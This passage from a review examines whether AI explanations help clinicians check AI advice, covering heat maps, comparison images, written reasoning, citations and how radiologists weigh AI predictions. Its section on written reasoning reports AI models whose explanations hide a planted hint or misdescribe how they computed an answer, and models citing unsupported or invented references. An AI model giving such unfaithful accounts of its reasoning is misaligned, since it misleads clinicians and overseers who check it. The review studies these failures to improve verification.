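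The type of explanation can also change how persuasive the advice is. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice and either a local or a global explanation. Local explanations marked the features on the X-ray that supported the advice, while global explanations compared the X-ray with typical examples of the diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations thus improved accuracy only when the advice was correct, whereas better checking should have improved it in both situations. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, note that the physicians were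 largely unaware of the explanations' influence.

Less experienced readers may gain the most when the advice is right. Gaube and colleagues returned to chest X-rays in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) and varied whether the AI advice came with a mark on the image. Marked advice helped physicians who weren't radiologists considerably, and radiologists much less. That makes sense, since radiologists are more likely to have found the spot already. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mark over a false finding would mislead the physicians who benefited.

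These experiments tested the image models of their time, or advice that imitated them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so fewer reach the clinician, but greater accuracy doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot on a heat map. If those mistakes are subtler, they could be harder to spot.

### Newer systems: more confidence, uncertain accuracy

The study by Kraft and colleagues at first seems to show a large benefit from explanations. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings, aided by AI suggestions that came either with or without explanations. The explanations included the model's confidence at each moment and the signals that had contributed most to each suggestion. When the scorers marked a recording by hand and then used the AI to review their work, their performance relative to the AI's was about 30% better with explanations.

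That figure depends heavily on how Kraft and colleagues measured performance. They divided the scorers' F1 score by the AI's F1 score on the same recording. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real arousals found with the share of marks that are correct. Each condition used a different recording, and the AI did worse on the one with explanations (0.66 against 0.75), which raises the ratio. The scorers' own F1 was 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of about 13%, but even that could reflect the recordings rather than the explanations.

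The study also counted marks as correct if they matched the annotations used to train the AI, which favored scorers who agreed with the AI. Kraft and colleagues therefore built a second standard from the experts' unaided marks. By that standard, reviewing with the AI didn't improve average F1, which stayed at 0.57. The average scorer's correct marks rose from 53 to 64, but false marks rose from 61 to 90. These averages combine reviews with and without explanations, though scorers generally added more marks when they saw explanations. The second standard is also unreliable, because the experts agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

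All eight scorers reported that the explanations helped them validate the AI's suggestions, and their average trust rating was 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without. One scorer believed that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but that scorer's false marks rose from 156 to 236 after reviewing with the AI. Explanations roughly doubled the time the work took.

The explanations did show that the model relied most on breathing and pulse, whereas the scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. A scorer who knows this has good reason to check the brain-wave trace before accepting any of the model's suggestions, but she can't tell from this which suggestions are wrong.

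*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) also found a clearer rise in confidence than in accuracy. It tested AICare, a system that uses health records to predict the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and the risk of premature birth in twin and other multiple pregnancies. AICare shows a curve of the patient's risk over time, a list of factors, and a summary written by an LLM. Sixteen clinicians assessed five cases with AICare and five from a plain summary of the record. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.71 with AICare and 3.29 without it.

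Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of them, all nephrology staff at one hospital. These eight gave 25 correct answers out of 40 (62.5%) without AICare and 29 out of 40 (72.5%) with it. Four extra correct answers could easily be luck. The five senior clinicians improved and the three junior ones got worse, but the juniors' decline was only two answers in total. The trial also can't separate the effect of the factor list from that of the curve, the summary or the prediction itself.

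The interviews are more informative about checking. One chief physician noticed that the summary flagged a digestive disease although the record showed none. Anyone with access to the record could confirm that error in seconds. Another distrusted the system because it gave a lot of weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge. This kind of plausibility check gives much weaker evidence of an error, since the model might have found a real pattern. Senior clinicians also inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones. An interactive display isn't much use for checking unless the user knows what to look for.

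Studies that test explanations on the people who would use them are still uncommon. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková et al., 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications. It excluded 84 that contained no user study, 39 that didn't evaluate the explanation, and 18 that tested it on people without relevant knowledge. After further exclusions, 82 remained. The review left out studies with simulated AI so that it would cover only explanations a real system can produce. This rule is sensible, but it also excludes experiments in which investigators write the AI's wrong advice themselves.

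### What clinicians used when they could shape the tool

The infant-care team in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* designed its graph of five-second predictions by watching clinicians work. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanation they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations to see what questions the clinicians would ask.

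The model predicted a 1% risk for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed without asking any questions. It also predicted 1% for the second infant, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what in the video had led to the prediction.

The developers then watched three clinicians disagree about another infant. The one who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed ten seconds of the video, pointing at the movements, until her colleagues saw them too. This gave the developers the idea for the graph, which clinicians could use to find and rewatch the part of the video that had raised the estimated risk.

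For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part of the video and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when it appears alone. This gave them a specific reason to discount the rise. The graph also avoids much of the problem of faithfulness, because it directly plots the model's prediction for each part of the video.

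In the hardest case, the eighth infant, the model gave a 76% risk, while the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. They watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements. The infant did not do very well on the assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to follow the child more closely. The graph led them to look again, but they did not simply defer to the model.

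We don't know whether the model or the clinicians were right about that infant. The project included only nine infants and did not measure diagnostic accuracy. About nine in ten children in such screening programmes don't have cerebral palsy, so we learn little from frequent agreement that the risk is low.

### Comparison images

Two-factor retrieval (2FR) also gives clinicians something they can check visually. If the AI diagnoses a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, the display adds four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as showing a collapsed lung. The clinician can use them to remind herself what the condition looks like and compare them with the patient's X-ray. The images don't show how the AI reached its answer, so the method works with any model.

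*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* tested this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each type of display, and the AI was wrong on a third of the cases. The physicians' accuracy was:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
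| Diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, accuracy was highest with the comparison images (2FR), but only by four or five percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals of all three AI displays overlap widely (57% to 81% for 2FR). The paper reports 70% overall accuracy with 2FR, but that is roughly the figure for cases where the AI was right. Weighting the accuracy in right and wrong cases by how often each occurred gives about 55% for 2FR and 52% for each of the other AI displays.

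2FR seemed more helpful when physicians were unsure. Among diagnoses made with low confidence, about 30% were right with comparison images, 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. These percentages are based on too few answers to rely on heavily, but they are a reason to run a larger study.

The right-hand column shows no visible harm from wrong advice with any display, but physicians without AI got only 24% of those cases right, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether comparison images help physicians reject a wrong diagnosis. 2FR may make this harder, because when the AI's diagnosis is wrong, all four images show the wrong disease and the clinician sees no examples of the right one. Adding examples of the next most likely diagnosis might make the comparison fairer.

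The results also seem to conflict with those of Prinster and colleagues, whose physicians did better with marks on the X-ray than with typical examples when the advice was correct. They may not, because the two experiments used different displays and cases, and the advantage of 2FR over heat maps is small enough to be due to chance.

### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general reason for these disappointing results. It argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, unless they help the person verify the AI's answer. For a clinician, this means that checking the explanation has to be easier than solving the case without it, and that passing the check has to make the answer more likely to be right.

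A mark on a brain scan can meet both conditions. Searching every artery for an aneurysm takes a long time, but examining one marked bulge is quick, and a skilled radiologist can often tell whether it is an aneurysm. The cerebral palsy graph similarly directs clinicians to a few seconds of a three-minute video.

A heat map for grading a brain tumour fails the second condition. The neurosurgeon can easily confirm that the highlighted area covers the tumour, but she already knew where the tumour was. She needs to know whether it is high-grade, and to check that she has to grade it herself. Lists of factors often meet the condition only in part. A clinician can confirm in seconds that a blood result is correct, but deciding whether it deserves 20% of the weight can take as much thought as estimating the risk from scratch.

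Explanations could be useful even if they don't help with the case at hand. After seeing many of them, a clinician might learn where a model tends to go wrong, much as the sleep scorers learned that their model relied on breathing and pulse. That would justify showing explanations while clinicians train on a new system, but a separate experiment would have to test whether clinicians who learn this way catch more of the model's later errors.

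The argument also implies that explanations will help least when the AI misses something, because there is no marked bulge to examine or short video segment to replay. The radiologist can check a negative result only by searching the whole scan, as she would have done without the AI.

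## Do written reasoning and cited sources help clinicians check an AI answer?

Cited sources can help clinicians check an AI answer, but a passage that only seems to support a wrong answer can lead them to abandon a correct one. The evidence that written reasoning helps is weaker, because the doctors who saw reasoning in the main experiment also had a more accurate AI.

Suppose a physician describes a 70-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness to an LLM, which answers "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung. The LLM can explain step by step how the sudden onset, low oxygen and clear chest X-ray point to a clot. It can instead list five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a line or two on each, or attach guideline passages found by a search program. The physician can check "low oxygen" against the chart in seconds, but it is less clear whether an answer that passes this check is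 more likely to be right.

### Why written reasoning can differ from the computation

An LLM writes a word or part of a word at a time, each based on all the text before it. The written reasoning therefore becomes part of the input to the final answer, and it often improves that answer. But the network also processes the question directly, and it can produce an answer through computation that the written reasoning doesn't show.

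*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives simple examples of written reasoning that doesn't match what the model computed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced the network's internal activity found that it partly used something like a memorised table of sums, but the model described its method as the carrying procedure taught at school. In another example, a model writes that one side of a triangle is 16 cm long, then uses the correct length of 13 cm in a later step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. Barez, Wu and colleagues also surveyed 35 medical AI papers and found that 14 relied on written reasoning as an account of what the model had computed.

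An AI model's explanation can give medical reasons for an answer that really came from something else in the prompt. The clearest demonstration in medicine is *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 100 exam questions, with and without an added line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. With the added line, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

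Something similar could happen when a physician types "I think this is pneumonia" before asking for a diagnosis. The reply may argue for pneumonia and look like independent confirmation. The effect would probably be smaller, because a physician's suspicion is a weaker hint than a line stating the correct answer. She can avoid it by leaving her suspicion out of the first question.

Another test by Afolabi and colleagues is harder to interpret. They blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that the models had quoted as reasons, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The models may still have used the other quoted parts, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would make the same diagnosis if someone covered the word "fever", even though fever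 had been one of her reasons.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced clinical details in questions given to AI models. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still produced reasoning about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of such edits neither changed the answer nor appeared in the reasoning. Two clinicians reviewed a sample and judged the original answer still defensible after nearly every edit, so the failure was usually that the reasoning didn't reflect the change. These models are much weaker than the ones clinicians now use, and a physician can catch this kind of error just by noticing that the text discusses a different condition from the one she asked about.

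*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be complete and correct even though it did not cause the answer. That may not matter to a physician checking a single case. If every stated fact is in the chart and every step is medically sound, she has some reason to believe the conclusion, however the model reached it. But an argument can meet both conditions and still leave out a finding that suggests a different diagnosis. For the breathless woman, it might omit a rash and a new antibiotic, which would suggest an allergic reaction. Such an omission seems especially likely if the model wrote the argument to fit an answer it had already reached.

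*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) seems more reassuring. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, scores for the written reasoning closely tracked scores for the diagnosis (a correlation of 0.85). But reasoning scored highly only if it closely matched an expert panel's reasoning, which an argument for the wrong diagnosis is very unlikely to do. A physician with a real patient has no panel's answer to compare the reasoning with.

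### Reasoning, ranked lists and plain answers

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the text changes what doctors do with it. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for the same 20 cases from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which makes 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

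| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points | 63–80% for the first item |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain with reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Radiologists who saw reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a plain diagnosis, although the confidence interval for that difference nearly reaches zero (0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists in every group were less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

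In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer (last column). This gives little support to the study's conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often with reasoning (91–94% of the time, against 81–90%). The reasoning may therefore have made good advice more convincing without making bad advice easier to spot, as marks on the X-ray did in Prinster's experiment.

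A bigger problem is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changes its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right this way, compared with 15 when it gave a plain answer. The extra correct case could account for up to five points of the 7.2-point advantage.

To remove this difference, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction also removes the cases where AI support makes the most difference. They also ran a regression on all the cases, adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and it still favoured reasoning. But the adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses as equally likely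 to mislead radiologists, and the three formats were wrong on different cases.

The same doubt applies to the ranked list. Its first item was wrong in seven cases, though the correct diagnosis was further down the list in three of them. Radiologists may have made the same mistake alone in some of these cases. Their unaided first answers would settle this, but nobody recorded them. Still, the gap between 63–80% and about 30% is large. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the doctor stops thinking of other possibilities. That could explain why radiologists stayed within the list, but not why they so often chose its first item.

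A cleaner experiment would take one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each case and present both in all three formats.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) came closer to that by keeping the AI's accuracy the same for every type of explanation. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI's finding was right 70% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same image model supplied all the findings.

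Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map together. They still liked text best. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, perhaps because a misplaced highlight is easier to recognize as a mistake than a fluent but incorrect sentence.

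Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, regardless of whether the AI's finding was right. For example, an explanation can accurately describe a real shadow but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the finding was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, participants were about ten percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. Checking an explanation line by line can therefore mislead doctors, because each observation they confirm makes the wrong conclusion more believable.

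Combining text with a heat map worked best when the explanation and the advice were both good or both bad, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When one was good and the other bad, explanations tended to do harm. Doctors can't know in advance which situation they are in, so the result is more useful to designers than to doctors.

The texts in this study were short, report-like descriptions from a small model, whereas Spitzer's radiologists read nearly 200 words of argument on average. The two experiments therefore don't directly contradict each other, and neither shows that text helps doctors reject wrong advice.

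### How an LLM finds and cites a source

A citation points the clinician to a source that the LLM didn't write. The citation's usefulness depends partly on how the LLM obtained it.

An LLM can cite from memory, writing references that resemble those in its training text. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 this way on 40 medical questions. When the prompt asked for ordinary citation styles, only 45% to 83% of the references could be matched to an article in PubMed, the main index of medical research. A small checking model, which read only titles and abstracts, judged that about half of GPT-5's matched references did not support the claim. The full articles may support some of these claims.

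In retrieval, a program first searches a collection of documents, and an LLM then answers using the results. One example is CORA, which Chanda and colleagues built for dermatology questions. Its library for the physician study held 72 clinical guidelines and a textbook, cut into short passages. A program converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the physician's question in the same way and picks out the 50 closest passages. An LLM then checks whether they contain enough to answer the question. If not, it rewrites the query to look for what is missing and searches again, for up to three rounds. Another program ranks the results, and the top ten passages go to the LLM that writes the answer, which is instructed to use only those passages and list the ones it used.

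Retrieval largely solves the problem of invented references. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar et al., 2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a retrieval tool for clinicians, and confirmed no fabrications. The study did not test whether the sources supported the tool's claims. Ensuring that they do is harder, because the search finds passages that resemble the question, and a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact in the answer. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

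*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on a stricter task, in which they had to answer 222 questions from four heart and diabetes guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims.

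Most of the shortfall came from claims that the quotations only partly supported. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day from the 12th week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation contained the dose and the purpose but not the timing. A physician who sees the dose confirmed could easily assume that the guideline confirms the timing too, and it may well do so. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, they found full support for 85.1% of its claims. The model had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it. However, a physician can't tell an incomplete quotation from an unsupported claim without opening the guideline. The test conditions were also favourable, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the questions from the guidelines and knew the answers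 were there.

Human authors also miscite sources. Jin, Fang and colleagues ran their checking model on 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the statements they accompanied. Two reviewers examined a sample of 100 flagged citations and confirmed 32 as real errors. An AI answer can therefore quote a guideline exactly and still be wrong, because the guideline may have miscited its source or be out of date.

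### What physicians do with citations

Chanda and colleagues measured how citations affect the decisions of 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from the AI system CORA with its cited passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could install on its own computers.

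The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and CORA was right (a RAIR of 64.3%). They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and CORA was wrong (an RSR of 64.6%).

The two rates are almost equal, but missed corrections would affect more patients than harmful switches. The physicians missed 61 chances to correct themselves and gave up 17 correct answers to follow CORA's wrong advice. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have been right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The 17 harmful switches still matter because, unlike a missed correction, a harmful switch leaves a patient worse off than she would have been without AI.

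Both rates changed greatly with how the physician had rated the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions, while those who saw no support almost never did.

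Using citations as a check is reasonable, because answers with supportive citations were much more likely to be right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority saw a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when it didn't. But 65.8% is still fairly high, and CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the right-hand column of the table. By distrusting unsupported answers, physicians kept 23 correct answers of their own but also 33 wrong ones.

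The lower left figure, 34.8%, is the most worrying and the least certain. It rests on 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't randomise support. The physicians rated the passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated vague passages generously, even though the instructions told them to judge the passages separately from the answer. Difficult questions could produce the same pattern if they make physicians unsure of their first answer and also turn up passages that seem to fit several diagnoses. Some of CORA's "wrong" answers might also be cases where a guideline disagrees with the exam's answer key, and switching would then be sensible.

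To find out whether apparent support causes the switching, investigators would have to show physicians the same answer and randomize whether it came with a passage that proves it, a passage that only concerns the same disease, or no passage. Chanda and colleagues had no group without citations, so even the overall gain could come from CORA's answer alone, or partly from physicians thinking about the question twice.

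The study also set up better conditions for checking than a clinic would. It used only questions for which the search had found enough material, 45.5% of the dermatology questions in the full collection. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue. In a busy clinic, a doctor may see a citation and never open the source. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased non-experts' trust in an LLM's answers.

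Trust is therefore a poor goal for designers of citation tools, though some trials adopt it. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) evaluated a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) found that checking an LLM's cancer advice claim by claim made clinicians trust it more. Such tools may well improve decisions too, but to show that, trials would need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

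### Checking by one's own knowledge

Physicians say they check a chatbot's answers mostly against what they already know. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 American generalist physicians for *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, after each had used ChatGPT-4 on three mock cases. They summarise the physicians' approach as "physician as filter", meaning that the chatbot suggests possibilities and the physician uses her knowledge and experience to decide which are relevant to the patient. The physicians' trust in an answer depended on how well they knew the subject, and it was lower when the chatbot gave no references.

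Checking an AI answer against one's own knowledge works well on familiar subjects. An experienced physician will immediately notice an absurd dose of a drug she prescribes every week. This kind of checking can also help her with a diagnosis she knows but hadn't thought of, because recognising a good suggestion is easier than coming up with it. But it fails where she most needs help. If she doesn't know the disease, she has no knowledge to check the answer against, and if she is confidently wrong about it, she will reject the correct answer.

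Chanda's physicians gave a wrong first answer in 215 of their 736 decisions. In those cases, they ended up with the right answer 64.6% of the time if they judged a citation supportive and 23.9% if they didn't. As before, this doesn't show that the citations caused the difference, but a source can supply a fact that the physician lacks. Judging the source also takes some knowledge, though usually less than making the diagnosis. A doctor who has never seen a rare skin disease can still notice that the cited passage describes how to treat it but not how to tell it from rosacea.

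## How do clinicians weigh an AI prediction against their own judgement?

Clinicians tend to give an AI prediction less weight than it deserves, and they often overlook that the AI used the same evidence they did. Together, these mistakes can cancel out the benefit of an AI that is more accurate than most of the clinicians using it. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice mainly show clinicians following wrong advice. When the AI makes only natural errors, clinicians may reject correct advice much more often than they follow wrong advice.

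### The ideal: count only what the AI adds

A radiologist who sees a 20% chance of a nodule is giving it odds of 0.25, which is the probability of a nodule divided by the probability of no nodule (0.20/0.80). New evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often that evidence turns up in patients with a nodule than in patients without one. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the ideal is:

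log-odds with the AI = own log-odds + log(likelihood ratio of the AI result, given what she already knows)

The words "given what she already knows" make a large difference. Suppose the AI flags 80% of films with a nodule and 20% of films without one. The likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise her odds from 0.25 to 1 and her probability from 20% to 50%.

But her estimate is 20% because she has noticed a faint shadow, and the AI also tends to flag films with faint shadows. Suppose that among such films, the AI flags 90% of those with a nodule and 60% of those without. Out of 100 such films, 20 have a nodule. The AI flags 18 of these and 48 of the other 80, so 18 of the 66 flagged films have a nodule, or 27%. For her, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, because the flag mostly reflects the shadow she has already seen.

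An AI adds more when it draws on evidence the clinician lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only above a certain probability. If 1 in 100 patients has the disease, and the doctor's findings and the AI's each have a likelihood ratio of 20, either one alone gives a probability of 17%, which might be too low to justify treatment. If the two are independent, together they give 80%, which could be high enough.

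### Two ways to get it wrong

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper revised in 2025, describe what people actually do by adding two weights to the ideal:

log-odds with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI result) + d × own log-odds

The weight on the AI is b and the weight on one's own judgement is d. Both are 1 in the ideal. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so the clinician underweights the AI relative to her own judgement. (They call the opposite, b larger than d, automation bias, which is a more specific use of that term than the usual one.)

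Signal dependence neglect is a mistake about the likelihood ratio itself. It means treating two readings of one image as if they were independent, which for our radiologist means using 4 when she should use 1.5. The two mistakes can occur together:

| How she uses the flag | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap, full weight (b = 1) | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Ignores the overlap, half weight (b = 0.5) | 0.25 × √4 = 0.5 | 33% |
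| Allows for the overlap, full weight (correct) | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
| Allows for the overlap, half weight | 0.25 × √1.5 = 0.31 | 23% |

In the second row, she gives the AI only half the weight she thinks it deserves, and her estimate is still too high. If she orders a CT scan whenever her estimate is above 30%, she will now order one that she should not order and would not have ordered without the AI.

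If automation neglect were the only problem, showing clinicians the AI's predictions would never make their decisions worse on the available evidence. A radiologist who allows for the overlap but underweights the AI adjusts her judgement in the right direction, but not far enough, as in the last row. She will sometimes fail to change a decision she should change, but an ideal reasoner would also make any change she does make.

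Ignoring the overlap can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Say a different AI gives a probability rather than a flag, and it gives 35% for a film she had put at 25%. If the AI usually gives about 50% for films like this when the disease is present, and about 35% when it is absent, she should lower her estimate, even though the AI's higher figure looks like mild support for disease.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

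Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with AI predictions, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a Stanford model that was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several conditions. It had no access to the history.

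Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. To measure how individuals changed their minds, the investigators also had 33 radiologists read films from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a film. Another 35 read films from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it.

The correct answers came from five experienced chest radiologists. A condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

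The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided prediction had an AUC of 0.88, so each prediction contained information that the other lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the panel's answers. With the X-ray alone, their probabilities were off by an average of 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's predictions increased this average error by 0.003, a difference well within chance, while clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. This small gain shows that radiologists could use information the AI didn't have. For example, a patient's cough makes it more likely that a cloudy patch is pneumonia.

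The average combines gains and losses. The radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it when it gave a probability below 20%, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. An ideal reasoner would have learned little from a middling prediction without becoming less accurate, so this harm is strong evidence that the radiologists were combining the evidence incorrectly.

The AI also seemed to help when the radiologists were unsure and to hurt when they were confident that a condition was absent. The evidence for this is weaker, because the investigators grouped cases by the radiologists' unaided answers and then measured the AI's effect against those same answers. A radiologist who confidently and correctly rules out a condition has little room to improve on a second reading, and will sometimes do worse by chance.

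### How much weight the AI received

Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of their model to the readings of radiologists who had seen the same patient with and without AI. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted much better than the two in which they account for it. It estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight that would be correct if it were independent evidence.

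For the radiologist with the faint shadow, these weights raise the estimate from 20% to 30% if we leave out the model's constant term, still above the correct 27%. Part of the excess comes from d, the weight on her own judgement. If she had given her judgement full weight, she would have reached 26%, which is almost exactly right, but only because the two mistakes happen to offset each other in this example.

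The investigators also divided the cases by what would happen to a reader who gave the AI full weight but ignored the overlap. Negative numbers mean that errors became smaller:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Radiologists' change in error | Ideal reader's change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 24.7% | −0.111 | −0.238 |
| Right direction, possible overshoot | 53.8% | +0.033 | −0.009 |
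| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 | −0.083 |

When each row is weighted by its share of cases, the average change in the radiologists' error is almost exactly zero, because small losses in three quarters of the cases cancelled large gains in the other quarter. The ideal reader's average error fell by about 0.08, more than a third of the original error. A person is unlikely to do as well as the ideal reader, which is a statistical model that learned from the panel's answers how to combine the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own. Still, the gap suggests that most of the AI's potential benefit was lost when radiologists combined the two themselves.

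The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they underweight the AI. The estimate of 0.26 assumes that the radiologists' stated probabilities are accurate, but people who say "5%" may be right less often than that implies. Correcting each radiologist's probabilities for this first raised b to 0.59 and lowered d to 0.62, which makes the weights nearly equal and leaves little automation neglect. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best, although all three versions fitted worse than before.

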